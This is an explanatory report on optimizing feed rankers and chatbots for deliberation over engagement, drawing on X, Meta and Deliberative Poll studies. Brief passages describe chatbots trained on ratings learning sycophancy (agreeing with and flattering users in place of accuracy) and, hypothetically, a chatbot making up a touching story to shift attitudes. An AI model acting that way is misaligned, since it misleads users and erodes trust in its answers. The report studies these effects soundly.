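# Can recommender and conversational AI be optimized for deliberation rather than engagement?

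## Engagement and deliberation as goals for AI systems

Much of what people now read about politics and one another reaches them through two kinds of AI system. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos a person sees on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube or X. Conversational systems, or chatbots, write answers to whatever a person types. Engineers build both by choosing a measurable quantity, called the objective, and adjusting the system to make it as large as possible. For most social media feeds the objective is engagement, measured by clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. Some researchers would like to aim for deliberation instead, in which people who disagree weigh reasons for and against a proposal together, with balanced information and an equal chance to speak. This is difficult because how well people weigh reasons is harder to measure than how often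 they click.

### How a feed ranker works

A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so a program has to pick a few and order them. According to a comparison of major platforms' feeds published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, all of them work in the same three stages. First, a program gathers candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts have reacted to, and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has watched or read. Next, a program called the ranker scores the candidates to set their order. Last, the platform assembles the feed, spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements.

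The scoring is simple arithmetic on top of very complicated predictions. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

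Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A joke with a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply from the user scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An insulting post about the user's political party, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the joke ranks first, 0.21 to 0.11, even though the user and the predictions are the same.

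Deployed systems use more terms but have much the same structure. On LinkedIn, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), the predicted actions include a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes Instagram's late-stage ranker, which scores a few hundred candidates each time a user requests the feed. An automated search tunes the ranker's weights in live use to raise a few headline measures that the company has chosen. The objective is therefore defined partly by the weights and partly by the headline measures used to tune them.

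In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason for optimizing for engagement. A company may care about long-term results, but it cannot easily trace them to one decision about one post, whereas it can see immediately whether users react to each post in a feed. Engagement is also a proxy for revenue, since users who keep returning see more advertisements. Predictions of engagement are accurate in the aggregate but not very good individually. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms.

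What a platform promotes depends heavily on which user action it counts. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click. Uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, and the company switched to expected viewing time. Ranking by time also has problems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan argues that ranking by how long people pause over a post favors content they cannot help staring at but would never share.

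Companies train chatbots, like recommenders, towards a score. A company first trains a model on a vast amount of text. It then shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. With no gap the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Over many rounds, the company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher numbers. Some ratings come from paid raters who follow written guidelines. Others may come from users pressing a thumbs-up button, which is engagement in the ordinary sense. Companies also use other kinds of training, such as rewarding computer code that passes its tests. But to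 the extent that ratings steer the chatbot, it learns to produce answers that people approve of when they read them, which can include agreement and flattery in place of accuracy (researchers call this sycophancy).

### Deliberation and its possible results

Deliberation is a process defined by four conditions: participants have balanced information, they give reasons for their positions that others can examine, everyone has an equal chance to speak, and people with opposed views are present. Organizers of "mini-publics" try to design them to meet these conditions. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes mini-publics as bringing together a representative random sample of citizens under impartial facilitators, as Ireland did on abortion law. An ordinary comment thread may include opposed views but meet none of the other conditions.

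None of the conditions for deliberation requires a particular outcome, so a group can deliberate well and still disagree. People who want evidence that deliberation helped therefore look for changes in the participants, but they tend to conflate four different ones. A participant may come to understand the other side, like its members more, agree with them, or move towards the political centre.

Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a plan to close her street to cars and believes that its supporters are cyclists with no interest in local trade. In a moderated discussion she learns that most of them are parents, that a van hit a child at the crossing last spring, and that they expect people on foot to replace the customers who now park outside. She can now state their case in words they would accept. She still finds them smug and thinks the plan would ruin her. Because she has also learned that they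 hope to close two more streets, she opposes the plan more firmly than before. She understands its supporters better, but she does not like them or agree with them any more than she did, and she has moved further from the middle of a scale from "for" to "against".

Other combinations are just as easy to construct. Someone can come to like a political opponent over a long conversation about dogs and learn nothing about their politics. A centrist who is convinced by one side's reasons moves away from the centre. Ovadya and Thorburn mention another case, in which people discover that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they had thought. This changes their beliefs about other people without changing their own views.

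These differences affect which goals a designer can fairly pursue. A designer who builds a system to reward agreement with one camp, or moderation for its own sake, takes a position on questions that users are supposed to settle. Understanding is a safer goal because it can improve without changing how people vote, but it is hard to observe within a feed.

### Bridging

A well-developed proposal for building something like this into a ranker is called bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn call a system bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides", making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They say this does not mean making everyone believe the same things. They apply the idea to feeds, software for large civic consultations and human facilitators, because all of these direct people's limited attention. The same recommender could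 be strongly bridging or extremely polarizing, depending on how much weight its operators give to signs of bridging and how much to engagement.

No ranker can observe trust while it sorts posts, so it needs a stand-in. The usual one is to reward content that people from opposed groups both value, instead of content with the most total approval, and this narrower, countable thing is what "bridging" will mean for a ranker from here on. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives perhaps the simplest rule: find each group's rate of agreement with a statement, take the lowest, and rank the statements by that. Combine the rule with engagement, for two groups, and a workable objective follows:

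score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × (the lower of the two groups' approval rates)

The operator sets λ (lambda) between 0, which ranks posts purely by engagement, and 1, which ranks them purely by bridging. In another example with invented numbers, post 1 has an engagement score of 0.9 and is approved of by 80% of one group and 10% of the other. Post 2 has an engagement score of 0.6 and approval of 60% and 50%. Each post's bridging score is the lower of its two approval rates. At λ = 0, post 1 leads by 0.9 to 0.6. At λ = 0.5, post 1 scores 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 and post 2 scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so post 2 leads. For any λ, post 1 scores 0.9 − 0.8λ and post 2 scores 0.6 − 0.1λ. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.43, and post 2 leads above that value.

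The formula uses the lower approval rate instead of the overall one because a large majority can push up the overall rate by itself. If the group that likes post 1 makes up 80% of users, overall approval is 0.66 for post 1 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 0.58 for post 2, so a ranker that counted approvals would still put post 1 first. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) draws the same contrast, using a count of approvals as its engagement rule and the lowest approval rate across political groups as its bridging rule.

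A picture of a kitten with engagement of 0.7 and 70% approval in both groups would score 0.7 whatever the value of λ. It would beat post 2 at every λ, and post 1 once λ exceeds 0.25. Ovadya and Thorburn list cat memes as an example of the shallow content that diverse approval may encourage, and they ask what "bridging-bait" would look like once people began writing for the score. The formula has no term for whether a post gives reasons or touches on anything the groups disagree about, so a ranker could do very well by this objective without supplying any deliberation.

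Other proxies are meant to measure deliberation more directly. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) compares engagement and diverse approval with an automated text classifier's score, which averages seven traits of a comment, including reasoning, curiosity and respect. The score rewards the manner of an argument, but a courteous comment can still be one-sided. Platforms could also survey a few users and train a model to predict how the rest would answer. There is only weak evidence that showing people more posts from the other side helps, and Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that doing so indiscriminately may make relations worse.

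The formula also raises practical problems. The value of λ means little unless engagement and approval are on comparable scales. Someone must define the groups, or have a program infer them from past votes or ratings, as Community Notes, X's fact-annotation system, does. On a real platform, bridging would be one of many terms, and *Baseline and Incremental* warns that when engineers tune the weights jointly, adding a term disturbs the balance of all the others. More weight on bridging means less on engagement by definition, but the two goals may often favour the same posts. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how much engagement a platform would actually lose.

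People who post also respond to whatever the ranker rewards. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, bases much of its case on this. It argues that attention turns into money and power, so a ranking rule helps determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. The brief applies the same argument to chronological feeds, which reward those who post the most.

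### Measuring dislike between parties

Researchers mostly use surveys to measure how a bridging ranker affects people, and the outcome they measure most often is affective polarization. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own, as distinct from disagreement on policy. The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who rates Democrats 75 and Republicans 20 has a gap of 55 degrees.

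Her gap shrinks to 45 if her rating of Republicans rises to 30, but also if that rating stays at 20 and her rating of her own party falls from 75 to 65. A narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that people like their opponents more, and it is no evidence that they understand them. How much the gap matters is also in some doubt. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, link affective polarization to intolerance and lower social trust, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence tying it to political violence or support for undemocratic norms.

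Studies often report their effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation allows comparison between surveys that use different scales. If thermometer gaps in a population had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, a treatment that cut the average gap by 3 degrees would have an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a person in the middle of the ranking past about four people in every hundred.

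Stray and colleagues tested five alternative feed rankings on real users and found an effect that looks small or large depending on the unit. Averaged over the five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person past about one in a hundred others. The thermometer gap, one part of the index, fell by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to two and a half years of increase at the average rate of 0.6 degrees a year that the researchers give for recent decades. The index also includes questions about social distance, so one figure does not convert directly into the other. The trial detected no change in empathy with the other party, which is a reason not to read the smaller gap as greater understanding.

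Three questions apply to any feed or chatbot that its makers offer as an aid to deliberation: what it rewards, what changes in its users (their understanding, warmth, agreement or distance from the centre), and how that change comes about. The third question covers manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or misdirects a person's reasoning instead of giving it something to assess. For example, a survey might find that a user's rating of the other party rose by ten degrees over a month. It would record the same rise whether she had read the reasons of the party's supporters and found them better than she expected, the ranker had hidden the party's angriest members from her, or a chatbot had made up a touching story about one of its members.

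## What X's engagement-based feed rewards

X, called Twitter until July 2023, offers each user two feeds, which makes it convenient for studying the effects of engagement ranking. The default feed, "For you", ranks posts by predicted engagement and includes some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Any difference between the two feeds roughly measures what the ranker adds to the user's own choices.

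### Angry and hostile posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this difference in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user whether each tweet was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side and whether the tweet changed how the user felt about either side.

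The two feeds differed most in anger. Milli and colleagues found that authors in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more of it. If anger followed a bell curve, that would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Partisanship and hostility towards the other side were each 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed. These figures come from readers' judgments, and a partisan reader may see hostility that the author didn't intend. But the researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, the questions about authors, and its answers showed the same pattern.

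Readers of the ranked feed reported slightly more happiness, but also more sadness, more anxiety and, above all, more anger (0.27 standard deviations). The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, because they thought a company that tests its feed for return visits would end up pleasing its users. After reading the ranked political tweets, readers felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own side by 0.08.

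The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also answered questions about every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past many. The audit recorded reactions to single tweets minutes after people read them, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

### What users said they wanted

Users' ratings give mixed evidence on whether the ranker shows angry tweets because people like them. Overall, users preferred tweets from the ranked feed to those from the chronological feed by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranker's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had nevertheless shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer.

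Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They gave each of the twenty or so tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

It also had a serious drawback for deliberation, which needs opposing views to be present. Almost all of the fall in partisan tweets came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The hostile tweets that disappeared were mainly attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers also found no significant difference from the engagement feed in how readers felt about the two parties.

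Many tweets tied on the three-point score, and a small adjustment, breaking those ties in favour of tweets without hostility, worked better. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranker. Users may have been willing to read civil tweets from opponents but found few among those tweets.

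### Replies and the values users hold

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) assesses the feed against users' basic values, a broader measure than their stated preferences about single tweets. The researchers studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They surveyed how much each person cared about 19 values from a standard psychological scheme, including tradition, caring and the protection of nature. They used a language model tuned on human judgments to label the values expressed in posts. They then estimated, among posts from accounts each person followed, which values made a post more likely to reach the "For you" feed.

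The ranker favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

To compare this with what users cared about, the researchers correlated two orderings of the 19 values. A score of 1 means the orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Users' values matched the content of the accounts they followed fairly well, with a score of 0.30, but the score was −0.15 for the content the ranker amplified. From a pool of posts that suited users, the ranker on average picked the ones that suited them less.

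The proposed explanation is that people reply to posts for different reasons than they like them. X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At a weight of 27, the ranker would show a woman who loves the countryside a post mocking a new national park above a photograph of a forest, even if she were 15 times as likely to like the photograph as to write an indignant reply to the post. If she replies, the model uses that reply as another example and raises its estimate that she will reply to similar posts.

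Epstein and colleagues checked this against what participants did during the day after they installed the researchers' browser extension. The scores below use the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

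Likes and reposts fit people's values, but replies barely do, as the explanation predicts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they would carry about two thirds of the total weight if each reply counted 27 times as much as a like and every other interaction counted the same as a like.

The party gap has at least two possible sources. Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they object to, or X may have more posts they object to. The researchers found that the posts with the most engagement on X fitted Republicans' values better, so Republicans who reply are more often replying to posts they find congenial. In a replication, the score for what the ranker amplified was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a gap between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence that X's ranker works against everyone's values.

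The evidence for the reply mechanism is thin. It comes from 961 interactions by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies, split between two parties. In the paper, the researchers call their findings "consistent with" the mechanism and ask for a causal test. Their article for general readers, republished by Stuff, calls the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun", a stronger claim than 65 replies can support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table show the opposite.

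When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This supports the milder claim that engagement ranking does not track users' values, but does not show that it works against them. Sorting by values could also create echo chambers, the same drawback as the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated. Epstein acknowledged this risk in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), calling the prospect of value echo chambers "very scary".

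X has changed the ranker since the audits of 2023 and 2024, so they no longer describe it exactly. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said on X that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of what he called ragebait. According to 404 Media, he added that in July the company had multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. In December 2026 Mick, an independent reader of X's public code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that posts labelled as fishing for replies earn no points for those replies, though he couldn't confirm that this rule was in force. By his reading, a reply between people who follow each other is worth 20 points and a like 0.708, so such a reply still counts about 28 times as much as a like.

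### Switching the ranker on and off

None of this shows that the ranked feed changes people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether it does. The researchers paid US users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had used the ranked feed before and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the ranker on and switching it off.

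Switching from X's chronological feed to its engagement-based feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved some opinions to the right. Among people who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Similarly, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, against 33% of those who stayed. An index of all the questions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

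Switching the ranker off did almost nothing. Engagement fell a little, by an amount that chance could explain, and opinions stayed where they were.

The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranker even after turning it off. The researchers compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news organizations (11% against 27%), and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People newly exposed to it began following more conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts were then 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

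Another possible explanation is that the people who started on the chronological feed already differed from the rest, since they had deliberately chosen it. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to even out such differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still make these people respond differently.

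The experiment did not detect a change in affective polarization or party support in either direction. By contrast, the audit by Milli and colleagues, who studied the same platform a few months earlier, found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents. Both results can be true, because a tweet may change how a reader feels for only a few hours. Attitudes to the parties are also long settled, whereas in 2023 many people were still forming a view of the Trump investigations.

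For people who had the ranker switched on, the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations either way on an index that combines affective polarization with partisanship. The null result therefore rules out a large effect over seven weeks, but not one as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found, on a somewhat different index, when they tested alternative rankings.

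### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The best-known evidence that feed ranking does not polarize people comes from the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for a random group of users and followed them for up to three months. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related studies of reshared posts and of sources users already agreed with, on the same platforms, also found no effect on attitudes.

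These experiments tested whether removing the ranker for one experienced user changes that user within three months, and it seems not to. They didn't test what happens when a person is first exposed to the ranker. The comparable half of the X experiment, in which people had the ranker switched off, also gave a null result, but the other half did not. So the 2020 findings are equally compatible with a ranker that had shaped people's opinions, or their lists of followed accounts, years earlier and with one that never had any effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment did become less polarized. But leaving also removes the friends, the news and the arguments, so that result can't be attributed to ranking.

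Given the null results, the popular proposal to give people a chronological feed probably won't reduce polarization, at least within a few months. Some of the reranking trials described later suggest that a ranker designed for that purpose might reduce it.

### What authors learn to write

All of these experiments changed what some readers saw but not what authors wrote. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they therefore miss a second effect. People who post learn which messages the ranker gives an audience, and over time this changes the posts available to everyone. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that people repeat whatever the algorithm rewards because they want attention and status. YouTube's uploaders did this with lurid thumbnails when the company ranked videos by clicks.

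A short experiment on individuals can't detect this effect because both groups see posts from the same pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts were hostile before a platform began ranking by engagement, and that authors seeking replies raised this to 20% over some years. The ranker favors hostile posts, so they make up 30% of the ranked feed. If an experimenter moves a thousand users to a chronological feed, the hostile share of what they see will fall from 30% to 20%, and the experimenter will attribute only 10 points to the ranker. Its full effect is 20 points, because the chronological feed also includes the 10-point increase from authors who are still writing for the millions of users whose feeds haven't changed.

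Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own audit, which used the chronological feed as its baseline. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets, the audit understated the ranker's influence. The same problem arises with the accounts people follow, and the X experiment showed directly that the ranker changed whom people followed.

For authors the evidence is more circumstantial. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the opposing political group attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, which gives authors who want engagement a reason to write them. But the finding is a correlation, and it doesn't show that anyone changed what they wrote. The researchers also couldn't tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. A proper test would have to change the ranking for whole communities, so that it affected authors'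 audiences too, and run long enough for authors to notice. Platforms are much better placed to do this than outside academics. Until then, the possibility that ranking changes what authors write isn't evidence of harm, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the null results that the ranking is harmless.

The evidence that engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their attitudes. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking showed users angrier and more hostile political posts than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow, and users said they didn't want those posts. It is still unproven that the ranking makes people dislike their political opponents more in any lasting way. A ranker that shows fewer hostile posts is a real improvement, but its designers need separate evidence before they can claim that it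 makes anyone less polarized, let alone better at deliberating.

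## America in One Room: what organized deliberation changes

Designers who want a feed or chatbot to promote deliberation need to know what deliberation does to people under good conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin first tested in the 1990s. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss balanced materials in moderated small groups. The aim is to estimate what people would think if they had time, information and opponents to argue with, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now, even if they have hardly considered the question. Researchers have since used these estimates as a benchmark for chatbots' influence. Each participant fills in a confidential questionnaire, so researchers can see whose views changed. Unlike members of a citizens' jury, participants don't have to agree on a recommendation.

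### The weekend in Dallas

America in One Room took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the US presidential primaries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, who ran the event, describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited registered voters from a nationally representative panel. Of the 526 who came, 523 completed the event. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 people from the same panel, who answered essentially the same questionnaires but received no materials and joined no discussions.

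Before seeing any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants then received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Subject experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked the briefing for accuracy and balance.

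In Dallas, the organizers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. For each subject, a group spent 90 minutes discussing the competing arguments with a moderator trained not to reveal their own views. The group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and the panel answered them in a 90-minute session attended by all the groups. Groups could send factual questions to neutral fact checkers. There was never a show of hands. Just before leaving on Sunday, participants rated the 47 proposals again.

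### How far the parties moved

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that at least 15% of each party chose the opposite end of the scale from the other party's 15%, and most members of each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, though one of the 19 is a proposal on a Pacific trade agreement where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. They count 20 when the changes are compared with those in the control group, whose views hardly changed.

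| Average rating, before and after | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 to 9.25 | 4.64 to 6.11 | 4.10 to 3.14 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 to 7.94 | 3.50 to 2.96 | 4.59 to 4.98 |

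The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% after it. Democrats already opposed reducing admissions and became more opposed. Both parties turned against the savings bond, which Democrats had initially supported more. In each of the first three rows, the gap between the parties narrowed while one party moved away from the midpoint of 5, so the narrower gaps are not evidence that deliberation makes people centrists. On average, participants moved to the left in four of the five subject areas and to the right on the economy.

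The researchers suggest that many partisans had heard only one side's arguments, and that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their views to others. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of these two factors from those of the rest of the weekend.

Participants also came to like the other party more. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6 degrees, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. Both remained well below 50. The control group's ratings barely moved. Participants' ratings of their own party changed by less than 3 degrees, so the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed because they warmed to the other side. Relative to the controls, it narrowed by about 10 degrees for Democrats and 15 for Republicans, compared with about 1.5 for the alternative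 feed rankings that Stray and colleagues tested.

People with the most extreme policy views warmed the most toward the other party. Republicans who had chosen 0 or 10 on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 degrees to 29. But there were only ten of them, and a rating that starts at 5 can hardly fall, so chance may account for part of the rise.

### A year later

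*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up surveys of both groups in July 2020, in the weeks before that November's presidential election, and just after it. By July, participants' policy views had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. Feelings towards the other party had reverted similarly. The researchers point out that this does not undermine a Deliberative Poll as a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. But it is evidence against the hope that a single weekend of deliberation makes people lastingly less hostile to the other party.

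In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91% versus 86%).

The researchers propose that a "civic awakening" explains how votes could differ after opinions had reverted. After the weekend, participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. By the following July they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference was absent at the end of the weekend, which suggests that they kept learning on their own. The effects were largest among people in the middle of the policy scale, who had been less engaged beforehand.

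The researchers tested the idea with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. Attention to the campaign, confidence in one's opinions and political knowledge each helped explain the intention to vote. The shift to the left over the weekend helped explain the preference for Biden only a little, raising the chance of intending to vote for him by about 2 percentage points overall and about 6 points in the middle group. If 2 in every 100 voters switch from Trump to Biden, Biden's lead grows by 4 points, but the two groups' leads differed by 24. The measured effect of opinion change on vote choice therefore explains only a small part of the gap, though the civic awakening may still be real.

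### Who agreed to come

Another possible explanation is that participants and controls differed from the start. NORC can invite people at random but can't make them accept, and spending a weekend in Dallas discussing politics takes much more commitment than answering surveys, which was all the controls had to do. A stricter experiment would recruit people willing to travel and then randomly choose which of them attend.

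Fishkin and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. Before the event, the two groups gave similar answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, and they did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The demographic and party differences between the groups also stayed stable from one survey to the next, so uneven dropout doesn't explain the voting gap. But this stability doesn't rule out differences that existed from the start. Republicans who went to Dallas, for example, initially rated their own party 67 degrees, against 71 among Republicans in the control group.

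The researchers also used the control group to build a statistical model that predicted votes from people's initial characteristics, including party, policy views and opinions of both candidates. When applied to the participants, the model was accurate for most but underestimated support for Biden among people a little left of centre. This is better evidence than the raw 24-point difference that the weekend changed some votes, because the model accounts for what people thought of the candidates beforehand. It also suggests that much of the raw difference comes from who attended.

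The evidence for changes over the weekend is stronger, because it compares participants' answers with their own earlier ones, and the control group's answers hardly changed in the same period. But it still describes only people who accept such an invitation. Some participants may also have reported more warmth than they felt, because they filled in the last questionnaire at the end of a friendly weekend whose purpose was obvious.

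### Replacing the moderator with software

Human moderators are expensive to train and hard to find in large numbers, so researchers at Stanford University built an automated one. According to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform works like a video call in which people queue to speak for up to 45 seconds per turn. The software follows a timed agenda, asks the group whether to keep discussing a proposal or move on, and nudges people who aren't taking part.

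The software also transcribes the discussion and scores it for offensive language. If a speaker's score passes a threshold, it privately asks the other members whether the speaker is being offensive, and if most say yes, it cuts the speaker off for a few minutes. Groups still write questions for experts. The software contributes no arguments, and the group decides when a topic is exhausted. Ashish Goel, who helped design the software, acknowledges that it can't read body language or sense undercurrents in the room.

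*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports on the second America in One Room, which used the platform in 2021.

In this 2025 paper, 962 participants discussed climate and energy in 104 small groups, and another 661 people served as a control group. Participants' answers shifted significantly relative to the controls' on 22 of the 27 most polarized questions. Most shifts were towards doing more about climate change, and Republicans moved furthest. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. The standard for "polarized" was looser than in Dallas, and only nine questions would have met the Dallas standard.

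A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, a link that hardly existed in the control group. Attending did not by itself strongly affect which party people wanted to control Congress.

A third event, on democratic reform, also used the platform. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that after 12 hours of discussion, the share of participants who said they respected the point of view of people who disagreed with them rose from 57% to 75%.

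These events differed from Dallas in topic and year as well as format, so they can't isolate the software's effect. A Finnish experiment, described in Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, can do so because it randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with automated moderation. All of them had the same briefing materials, discussion rules and access to experts. In every format, people learned, became less polarized and changed their opinions in the same direction, with only slight differences in degree. They moved towards a more liberal drug policy and away from cutting fuel taxes, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*.

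Software can apparently chair the discussions at much lower cost. But the Finnish participants still talked with one another, and that seems to matter. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the parts of the process separately. In those polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Why mixed groups matter

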